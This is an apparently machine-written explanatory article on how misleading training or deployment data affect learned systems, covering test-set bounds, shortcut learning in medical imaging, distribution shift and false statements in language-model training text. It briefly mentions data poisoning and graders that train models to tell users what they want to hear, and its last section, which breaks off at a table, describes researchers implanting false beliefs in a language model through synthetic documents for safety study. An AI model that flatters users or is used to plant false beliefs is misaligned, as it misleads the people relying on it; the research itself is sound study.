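# Reliability of learned systems when training or deployment data mislead them

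## What reliability means and how an environment can mislead a learner

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules a programmer wrote. Examples include spam filters, programs that read medical scans, and language models, which produce text by predicting how a passage continues. Such a system gets all its information about the world from data. If those data are misleading, it can give wrong answers with high confidence and still pass every test drawn from the same data. Philosophers have long studied this problem in people as part of epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Statistical learning theory, which Soviet mathematicians began to develop in the 1960s, describes part of the problem mathematically.

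### Learning from examples

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, uses email to explain the simplest case, supervised learning. A developer collects messages and labels each one "spam" or "not spam". A learning algorithm then searches a set of candidate functions for one that maps messages to labels with few mistakes. A loss function scores each answer. In the simplest version, a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one scores 0, so the average loss is the share of answers that are wrong.

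A function can fit its training examples perfectly and still have learned nothing. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below one half and +1 from there up. The function memorises the label of every training example and answers +1 to any other input. It makes no mistakes in training but is wrong on half of all new inputs, the same rate as guessing. This is why developers set aside some of the labelled data as a test set, which they use only to count the chosen function's mistakes.

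Language models fit the same scheme. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two phases of their training. In the first, the model receives the opening of a passage and predicts what comes next, and the algorithm adjusts the model to give the actual continuation a higher probability. The "label" is whatever the writer of the passage wrote. Later, users rate several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. In both phases, the algorithm compares the model's output with the facts only indirectly, through a text or a rating.

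### What success on a test set guarantees

Suppose that the examples come independently from a single source, which a probability distribution describes. For the training examples this source is the training distribution. The test error is the share of mistakes on *n* test examples. The expected error, which nobody can observe directly, is the average over endless further examples from the same source. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the standard link between them. For a function that the developer chose without using the test examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

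expected error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* ).

Here δ is the risk of an unlucky sample that the developer is willing to accept. With 10,000 test messages and δ at 5%, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so a filter that mislabels 3% of the test messages has, with 95% confidence, an expected error of at most about 4.2%. With 1,000 messages the margin is 3.9 points. The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to differ from its expected value.

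The probability applies to the random draw of the sample, before anyone has looked at it. Seldin remarks that a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, and a person who has seen only those tosses has no way to correct the false impression they give. The bound also assumes that the test set was not used to choose the function. If a developer tries *M* functions on the same test set and keeps the best, ln(1/δ) grows to ln(*M*/δ). In the example with 10,000 messages, trying a thousand candidates raises the margin from 1.2 percentage points to 2.2.

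All of this concerns the distribution that the sample came from. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Its accuracy can change dramatically even though both are in English. The cases that a system encounters in use form its deployment distribution, and any difference between this and the training distribution is a distribution shift. Grote and colleagues point out that statistical learning theory offers no guarantees under such a shift.

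The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the labels are true. The distribution in the theorem generates inputs and labels together, and an "error" is any disagreement with the generated label, even if that label is false. Suppose the people labelling email mistakenly mark every message from a certain bank as spam, and these harmless messages make up 5% of the mail. A filter that learns their rule gets a perfect score, because the same people labelled the test set, but it misfiles 5% of all mail. More test data only gives a more precise estimate of how often the filter disagrees with the labels. If a filter disagrees with the labels at rate *e*, and the labels are false at rate *q*, its true error rate on a two-way choice can lie anywhere between |*e* − *q*| and *e* + *q*. If *e* is 3% and *q* is 5%, the true error rate is between 2% and 8%.

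The error in the bank case is coherent, meaning that it follows a consistent rule, and an error of this kind can make a bad system look perfect. Random errors in the labels make a good system look worse than it is. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, a random tenth of the labels are wrong, so even the best possible classifier, which always gives the correct label, has a measured error rate of 10%.

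*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) draws the same boundary for benchmarks, the public test sets on which developers compare models. A benchmark score measures expected error if the test data are independent of the models, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough. A broader claim, such as that a model can classify images in general, needs further assumptions, and whoever makes the claim must supply evidence for them.

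### Reliability belongs to a process in an environment

Reliability is the share of a process's outputs that are true in a stated environment, and the figure is meaningless without that environment. A diagnostic program that is right about 95% of adults and 60% of children is 91.5% reliable in a clinic where nine in ten patients are adults, but 63.5% reliable in one where nine in ten are children. Reliability can also change over time. Grote and colleagues mention, for example, that many early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. Philosophers who tie justified belief to reliable processes still disagree about how wide a range of circumstances should count.

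An environment misleads a learner when its evidence systematically favours false outputs over true ones. This is worse than a merely hard environment, where thin or noisy evidence leaves a sensible learner unsure. It also differs from an unlucky sample, which becomes less likely as the sample size grows, because more data of the same kind from a misleading environment tends to make the learner more confident in the error.

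### Where the error gets in

A misleading environment is adversarial if someone intends it to mislead, and skewed otherwise. Either kind can mislead a learner at four points.

| Point of entry | Skewed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases are sampled | Chemists label only the compounds they had reason to test | A supplier hands over only the cases that flatter its product |
| What the text or labels say | Tired annotators mark newsletters as spam; web pages repeat a popular myth | An attacker plants false examples in the training data (data poisoning) |
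| How outputs are graded | Raters prefer answers that sound right | A rater rewards false answers on purpose |
| What arrives in use | A disease changes its symptoms | A spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through |

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use drug discovery to show how sampling can go wrong for good reasons. Laboratory tests are expensive, so few compounds have labels, and researchers chose those few carefully. The labeled compounds therefore do not represent chemical compounds at large. At the grading stage, Herrmann and Levinstein describe the methods in use as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. A model is not penalized for an error that raters cannot detect. In deployment, the system itself can cause the data to shift. Seldin gives the example of a program that predicts congestion on a network link. Once operators reroute traffic based on its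 predictions, the predictions no longer hold.

A test set that developers split off from the training data reveals none of these problems, because it was sampled and labeled in the same way. If the same raters grade the test, they miss the same kinds of errors they missed in training. The test set also predates deployment, so it doesn't include the inputs the system receives in use.

Intent matters because an adversary adapts. A filter that catches 99% of last year's spam may do very badly this year, since spammers need only find the kind of message it missed and send more of it. For such settings, Seldin drops the assumption that the future resembles the past. At the extreme, one party controls everything the learner receives. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that developers are nearly in this position with a language model, since they choose its training data and prompts. They could in principle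 trick it into terrible beliefs, acting as a "Cartesian demon", Descartes's imagined deceiver who falsifies all of a person's experience.

### What it means for a language model to believe something

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can believe anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that such systems genuinely have intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest attribution of mental states to models, in which a model's beliefs, like an animal's, need not be equivalent to a human's.

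As a working definition, a language model believes a claim to the degree that a single underlying level of confidence in the claim predicts the model's answers and choices across differently worded prompts. The idea comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), who tested how well it fits in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf secretly holds the werewolf role, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They gave a model 16 prompts for each case. In three they asked how likely the event was, and in the other thirteen they asked for a decision that depended on it, such as whether to accept a bet.

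The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number per case, between 0 and 1, governs all 16 responses. They inferred that number from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions also shifted when the researchers presented the same stakes as a bet instead of a probability threshold. For the best models, a single stated probability accounted for more than 90% of the predictive power, so asking a capable model how confident it is measures its belief, in this sense, fairly well.

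The evidence covers one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, which are a small part of what language models do. Beliefs in this sense are also unstable. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, the line of reasoning a model followed explained about half of the variation in its stated probabilities. A belief should therefore be attributed to a model together with the text in its context, and only loosely to the model alone.

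A belief in the working sense need not be true, which suits the study of deceived systems. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a belief is defective if it is not true, but a defective belief is still a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein, who look for beliefs in a model's internal activations, set stricter requirements. A belief-like state must be accurate on questions where one expects the model to be right, and it must also be coherent, work the same way across subjects, and guide the model's outputs. These requirements are a reasonable way to find beliefs in the first place, but they would work poorly for a deceived model, because its beliefs are false. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves leave systematically false beliefs for a later stage.

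### Coherence, consistency and calibration

The word "coherence" covers several properties, and a system can have one without the others. One is probabilistic coherence, which means obeying the axioms of probability. For example, confidence in a claim and in its denial must sum to 100%, and "Paris is in France and Proust was French" can't be rated more likely than "Paris is in France". *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models often violate these axioms when researchers gather a model's probabilities from separate conversations, but that the stronger models are mostly coherent within a single dialogue.

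Beliefs can also support one another. For example, the beliefs that the street is wet, that the river has risen and that it rained overnight are each more credible given the other two. Epistemologists usually mean this mutual support when they speak of "coherence", and the unqualified word is best kept for it. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) applies the idea to language models by checking whether a model that gets a fact right also gets the neighbouring facts right.

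Finally, consistency means giving the same answer when questioned repeatedly. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), models play a version of twenty questions in which the model secretly picks an object. The model may visibly contradict its earlier replies, or it may drift to another object while its replies stay compatible, which is a hidden inconsistency.

Giving the same answer every time, holding beliefs that support one another, and obeying the axioms of probability are three different properties. A model that always names Lyon as the capital of France is consistent, but its answers support one another badly if it also places the president and the parliament in Paris. The claims in a conspiracy theory can support one another closely even for someone who breaks the axioms by giving the theory a 70% chance of being true and a 50% chance of being false, which add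 up to more than 100%. A forecaster who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads obeys the axioms, although the result of one toss is no evidence about another.

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. For example, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true.

Coherence and consistency are attractive because people can check them without an answer key. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but anyone can check whether a model's confidence levels in the two options sum to one. Checking calibration does require an answer key, which usually comes from the same environment that may be misleading the model.

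Such inspection cannot always reveal whether an environment misled a system. Suppose an honest environment and a misleading one supply exactly the same data. The same training procedure, with the same random choices, would produce the same system in both, with the same confidence and the same supporting answers, so nobody could tell from examining the system which environment it came from. Real environments seldom mislead so perfectly. False text often conflicts with true text elsewhere, and a skewed sample may leave odd patterns. A trusted check, meaning a label or measurement whose correctness does not depend on the suspect data or system, would settle many cases, but often nobody has one. The question is then what a system or its users could learn, from the system and its data alone, about whether its environment misled it.

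## Skewed samples and shortcuts

A training algorithm relies on a feature to the extent that doing so reduces the average loss on the training examples, whether or not the feature has anything to do with the thing being labelled. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. Most cows in the training pictures stood on grass, so detecting grass was a good way to find cows. Grass is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. Animals take shortcuts too. The paper recounts an experiment in which rats, which see colour poorly, seemed to distinguish subtly different colours on the walls of a maze. They were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

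### A worked example

Suppose half the patients in a training set are ill, and a predictor sees two features of each patient's X-ray. The sound feature, a shadow on the lung, gives the right diagnosis for 80% of patients. The shortcut, the style of lettering on the image, gives the right diagnosis for 95%, because most of the ill patients came from a hospital with its own lettering. The two features are independent among the ill patients and among the well patients.

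The best possible predictor combines the two features with Bayes's rule. Since the labels are balanced, this means multiplying odds. The sound feature gives odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, and the shortcut gives 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If both point to the same label, the odds for that label are 4 × 19 = 76 to 1, a confidence of 76/77, or 98.7%. If they point to different labels, the odds are 19/4 = 4.75 to 1 for the shortcut's label, a confidence of 82.6%.

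In both cases the predictor gives the answer the shortcut indicates, and the sound feature changes only its confidence, so the predictor is right 95% of the time. A predictor that used the shadow alone would be right 80% of the time, so an algorithm that minimises training error will not select it. Training on more data from the same source will not change which predictor the algorithm selects.

Now suppose a new hospital adopts the predictor, and lettering there is unrelated to illness. The shadow is as informative as before.

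| | Share of cases | Confidence | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, features agree | 77% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Training, features differ | 23% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Training, all cases | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| New hospital, features agree | 50% | 98.7% | 80% |
| New hospital, features differ | 50% | 82.6% | 20% |
| New hospital, all cases | 100% | 90.7% | 50% |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated in training. At the new hospital, its accuracy falls by 45 percentage points, to chance, while its mean confidence falls by only about four points. When the features differ, it is wrong four times out of five but still more than 80% confident.

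### Selection bias and the asthma rule

Shortcuts often come from the way cases enter a dataset. Selection bias is the distortion that results when something connected with the answer affects which cases or outcomes appear in the data. In a well-known example from the mid-1990s, a large project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

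*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule matched the data because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Asthmatics with pneumonia are at much higher risk if they are not treated in hospital. The hospitals needed to know what would happen to these patients if they stayed at home, but the records mostly showed how they fared in intensive care.

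The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The team reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that one pattern, but nobody could tell what others like it the networks had learned, so the team chose logistic regression.

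Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They used a type of model that graphs the effect of each feature. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and its graphs clearly showed the asthma pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with no blood urea nitrogen measurement, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

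A developer can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing the asthma graph, but only if someone with medical knowledge looks at the graph and sees that it is wrong. The test score does not reveal the error, because the patients in the test set had received the same care.

### X-ray models that recognised the source of the image

In 2020 many research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. In some studies the comparison images came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were on average over 40, so a network could separate the classes by rib cage size alone.

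Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, used three general collections of chest X-rays and the main public collection of COVID-19 images. They blacked out a large square in the centre of each image, which hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which collection each image came from. The AUC was between 0.93 and 0.999 for every pair of collections. A network could therefore score very well on a test of COVID-19 detection by recognising the source of an image, without using signs of the disease.

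DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that networks trained in the usual way exploited such differences. The researchers combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. The resulting networks did well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the region of Valencia in Spain. X-rays carry a small marker that shows which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the collections. When the researchers moved the marker from a positive image to a negative one, the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by a factor of about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect.

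Collecting both classes from similar places helped less than one might expect. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) cropped each image to the lungs to remove lettering and arrows. They trained a network on COVID-19 images from Germany and images of other pneumonias from the United States. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from these sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. A score below 0.5 means that the learned features tended to indicate the wrong class. When both classes came from the health system of Valencia, the scores were 0.96 and 0.63. Because 0.63 is better than guessing, this network may have picked up some real signs of disease.

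A model's performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts. The published images, for instance, may have shown unusually clear cases. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler networks. A model that relies on shortcuts can also perform well at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the old ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, the model's score on an outside test will overstate its medical skill. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

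Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a classifier to identify which of four of the largest public chest X-ray collections an image came from, and it did so with near-perfect accuracy. They also trained seven types of network to detect common chest conditions, and the networks performed substantially worse on collections other than the one they were trained on.

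### Kinds of distribution shift

Whether a shift does harm depends on which part of the distribution changes. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the label. The joint distribution can be split in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*).

Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*), the mix of inputs, while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, a hospital may start to admit older patients, while patients with any given set of readings remain as likely to die as before. A model that gives the right probability for each kind of patient remains right, even if its average accuracy falls because more of the cases are hard to predict.

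Label shift is a change in P(*y*), the frequency of the labels, while P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. If a disease becomes rarer but looks the same in those who have it, the model's probabilities of illness become too high, but we can correct them if we know the new frequency of the disease. Suppose that in the worked example only 10% of patients are ill instead of half. The odds of illness before anyone looks at the X-ray are then 1 to 9 instead of even, so the model's odds of illness must be divided by nine. When both features point to illness, the probability of illness falls from 98.7% to 89.4%. When only the shortcut does, it falls from 82.6% to 34.5%, and the best answer changes to "well".

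The predictor in the worked example fails because the relation between input and label, P(*y* | *x*), changes, which many researchers call concept shift. The same lettering now goes with a different probability of illness. The asthma model would have had the same problem if a hospital had used it to send asthmatic patients home, because the same medical history would then have led to a different outcome.

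The inputs alone are not always enough to determine which kind of shift has happened. At the new hospital in the example, the two features agree in half of the cases and differ in the other half, and a pure covariate shift could produce exactly this mix. The predictor's mean confidence would be 90.7% under either shift. Its accuracy would also be 90.7% after the covariate shift, but it is 50% after the change in the lettering's meaning. To tell the two shifts apart, someone has to find out which patients are really ill.

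Knowledge of causes can help predict which statistical relations will still hold when the data shift. For example, lung disease can cause a shadow on the lung but not the lettering on the image, so the shadow is more likely to remain a reliable sign of disease. But Grote and colleagues point out that causal knowledge of a field is often incomplete, and that outside textbook cases it can be hard to tell whether relying on a given statistical relation makes a model more or less robust.

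### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the example so far, the training data favour the shortcut, so every successful training run will produce a model that uses it. Sometimes the data favour neither feature. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes, so a test set made in the same way could not show which one the network used. Once the objects were moved to other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had used position.

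D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this situation its current name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. The choice among them depends on arbitrary settings such as the random seed, which fixes the network's starting values and the order of the examples. Suppose both the shadow and the lettering were right for every patient in training. One run might produce a predictor that follows the shadow, and another run one that follows the lettering. Both would score 100% on the test set. At a hospital where the shadow is still always right but the lettering carries no information, the first would score 100% and the second 50%.

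D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by training the same systems repeatedly, changing only details such as the seed, and then giving them stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to reveal what a model relies on. The systems processed photographs, medical images, text and health records, and in every area, models with equivalent ordinary test scores had different stress test results. This spread distinguishes underspecification from cases where the training data favour the shortcut, because one would then expect all the runs to fail in the same way.

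The two problems also differ in whether fixing them lowers accuracy on the training distribution. Surgeons often draw in ink around skin lesions they suspect of being cancerous, and one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that isn't in the picture, so a network that ignores it must do worse on that distribution. In an underspecified problem, a sound predictor with an equally good test score already exists, and the developer only needs a way to select it. The choice of architecture can do this. For example, the convolutional networks commonly used for images could not have learned the rule about position in the stars and moons, because of how they are built.

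### Large pretrained models

The medical networks above were small by current standards, and their developers trained them on narrow collections. Vision-language models learn from vast numbers of images paired with text, which may include cows on beaches. But Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that enlarging a dataset would not remove its shortcuts, because systematic biases persist in large and varied collections. Recent studies partly support this warning.

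*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about real images that contain misleading cues and found that even the best models of the time frequently relied on those cues. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure in which current models still report objects that are absent from an image. An important cause is that those objects often appeared with similar backgrounds in training.

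The broadest evidence on scale comes from *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), which compares 194 publicly available models trained on 24 datasets. It uses worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group of cases a model handles worst. The predictor in the worked example is 95% accurate on average in training, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it fails on every patient whose lettering is misleading. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.59 depending on the kind of bias tested. At the same amount of data, carefully selected datasets improved worst-group accuracy by up to 25% over unfiltered ones. Scale has therefore reduced reliance on shortcuts but not ended it. The comparison covers models such as CLIP, which match images with text, so it is weaker evidence about the newest commercial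 assistants.

The worked example suggests why variety can help where quantity alone does not. Suppose a developer adds an equal number of images from a second hospital, where the lettering is uninformative. In the combined data the lettering is right 72.5% of the time, below the shadow's 80%, so the best predictor now follows the shadow. But this assumes that the predictor cannot identify which hospital an image came from. If it can, it does better in training by following the lettering at the first hospital and the shadow at the second. This is a real possibility, given how easily Rafferty and Rajan's classifier identified the source of an X-ray.

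### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to collect better data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, so that a model can't infer the diagnosis from the hospital. Having medical experts assemble the data also seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested COVID-19 X-ray collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in a popular collection assembled by computer scientists and in none of three curated by medical professionals, though such tests only find the shortcuts that someone thought to look for.

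If the data already exist, a developer can reweight them. In the worked example, the lettering is misleading for 5% of patients. Multiplying the weight of these patients by 10, and that of the others by about 0.53, makes the lettering right exactly half the time in the weighted data. The best predictor then uses only the shadow, with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence both in training and at the new hospital. To reweight the data, the developer has to know that lettering is a shortcut, have a record of it for every patient, and have enough patients for whom it is misleading. Among 1,000 patients there are only 50, and because they carry half the total weight, estimates from the weighted data are about as noisy as estimates from 190 equally weighted patients. Reweighting can't fix the COVID-19 datasets with one source per class, because they contained no such patients.

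Reweighting also lowers accuracy wherever the shortcut still works, in this case by 15 percentage points on the original distribution. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* found a similar trade-off. Further training on artificial examples made models better at resisting kinds of misleading cues they hadn't seen before, but worse overall.

Another family of methods trains a model on data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and favours relations that hold in all of them. If lettering predicts correctly 95% of the time at one hospital and 60% at another, while the shadow predicts correctly 80% of the time at both, the method keeps the shadow. Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, but it must vary between the training environments while the sound relation stays the same, and both conditions must also hold where the model will be used. The method can reject a sound relation, for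 instance if one hospital's older machines show shadows less clearly. It can also keep a shortcut, as it might with the patient's sex if COVID-19 were more common among men at every hospital in the study.

A related technique, unsupervised domain adaptation, trains a network to use only features that don't reveal which source an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this cannot work when each source supplies images of only one class. The source then identifies the diagnosis, so a network that discards all information about the source also discards all information about the diagnosis.

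## False statements in training text

Text from the web contains falsehoods and often contradicts itself. For example, one writer may claim that a remedy works while another denies it. In its first phase of training, a language model learns to predict both claims and receives no signal about which is right.

The best possible predictor of text that contains false statements reproduces how often they appear. Suppose 30% of the passages that answer a certain question give the same false answer, and nothing earlier in a passage indicates which answer will follow. The predictor with the lowest average loss then assigns that answer a probability of 30%. If the share is 60%, it assigns 60%, and a model that always outputs its most probable answer will get this question wrong every time. If a model assigns the true answer a higher probability than its frequency, the cause must be the way models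 learn, because minimizing the loss does not produce this.

### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether such a preference exists by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the text, the errors were random, so each incorrect solution contained its own plausible slip. In the other, the errors were coherent, because all incorrect solutions to a given type of problem used the same false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c* instead of *ab* + *ac*.

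For each problem in the random version, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that his error-generating program could have produced, about 12 on average. He then computed

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the wrong solutions on the list].

Half of the solutions in the training text are correct, so a model that reproduces the frequencies scores exactly 50%. The number of wrong solutions on the list does not affect this score, because their probabilities add up to the other half. A score clearly above 50% therefore shows that the model favours the correct solution beyond its frequency in the training text.

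The table gives the results for models of four sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Pair accuracy is an older measure of how often a model rates the correct solution above one particular wrong one.

| Parameters | Random errors: share of the correct solution | Random errors: pair accuracy | Coherent errors: share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
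| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution has a nine-point advantage over random errors but none over a coherent false rule. Scores against the coherent rule fall slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions are a little shorter and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. When the two solutions have the same length, the largest model scores 49.3%.

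The smaller models' low scores in the random version do not mean that they prefer errors. Krestnikov trained models of the same four sizes on related problems with no wrong solutions, where a perfect score would be 100%. The largest model scored 99.7%, but the smallest scored only 64.1% because it gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers it had never seen. The measure therefore understates any preference for correct answers in very small models. On a second set of problems, generated by a different program, the advantage over random errors already appeared at 12 million parameters, and at 86 million the share was 59.4%.

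### Why comparing answers in pairs overstates the effect

A model can score well on pair accuracy without preferring the truth, so the high score of even the smallest model does not establish such a preference. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to the correct solution and divides the rest evenly among 12 wrong ones, because it has not memorised which error went with which problem. Each wrong solution gets about 4.2%. The correct solution is more probable than any single wrong one, so pair accuracy is 100%, although the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training text. An experimenter can raise pair accuracy just by adding more kinds of error.

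When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the error in the training text, the largest model assigned the correct solution 77.6% of the probability. This is 27.6 points above chance, about three times the nine points he found when he counted all possible errors. Pair accuracy was 37.4 points above chance, about four times the nine-point figure.

How a model divides probability among errors still matters to its users, who mostly see its most probable answer. If half of the probability is on the truth and the rest is scattered, the most probable answer is true. When Krestnikov had the largest models write out solutions, choosing the most probable continuation at each step, the one trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems and the one trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. Scattered falsehoods can therefore do little damage to a model's answers even if the model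 has no preference for truth. Falsehoods that agree with each other do more damage because they concentrate probability on one false answer, which may become more probable than the true one.

The same difference appears when false solutions outnumber correct ones. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that reproduced the frequencies would give the correct solution 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, models usually favoured the more common solution. They favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the training text, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because a single rule produces only one false solution to each problem.

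### Errors that a model can predict

A coherent rule, unlike random errors, makes the wrong answer predictable and leaves only one possible wrong answer. To separate these effects, Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on texts that differed in how the wrong answer was chosen, and scored them against the same list of about 17 or 18 possible errors. When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8%. In another version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts the false solution added to a product. A model could learn this pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to 43.1% to 44.7%. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 48% to 49%.

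At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the false answer that the digit selected. Its share of the full list fell below 50% because other wrong answers also received probability, so the fall does not mean that these models came to prefer the false answer. The models may have shifted towards the false system or been less sure of the arithmetic, and the data Krestnikov kept are not enough to tell which.

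Krestnikov's original explanation was that training resembles data compression. Correct solutions all follow from a few rules, so a model can store them in little space, while it has to store random errors one by one. A coherent false rule takes as little space as a true one, so compression favours neither. If compression alone explained the results, more complicated false rules should do worse. Earlier versions of the paper claimed support for this, but Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim. In one experiment, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when he used two false rules instead of one, but the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In another, he increased the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64. The correct answer did better against the error in the training text, but not against the full list. He also withdrew the claims that the preference for truth appears at every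 model size and that models favour coherent errors over the truth.

Models did assign more probability to the correct answer than to one coherent false rule, the simplest in the experiment with constants. This rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. The correct answer had 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result, but it shows that consistency alone does not determine whether a false rule survives training.

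The paper is a preprint by a single author, who makes no claims about commercial models. Even his largest models are small by current standards, and nearly all the evidence comes from computer-generated mathematics. The nine-point advantage may also depend on a network's design, since a 413-million-parameter model with an older architecture scored only 51.2% on a similar test. A test on ordinary text gives some support to the result for coherent errors. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and trained models on equal amounts of original and altered text. The models favoured the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

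### Implanting a false belief in a trained model

Krestnikov's models had no other source of information about mathematics, whereas a commercial language model has been trained on a great deal of true text that can contradict a new falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how deeply such a model can come to believe something false. They wanted to know whether developers could use false beliefs as a safety tool, for instance to study how a model behaves in an invented situation.

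For each of 24 false claims, the researchers had one language model write about 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained another, Llama 3.3 70B, on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims fell into four levels of plausibility.

| Level | Example of a false claim | What the model has already read |
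|---|---|---|
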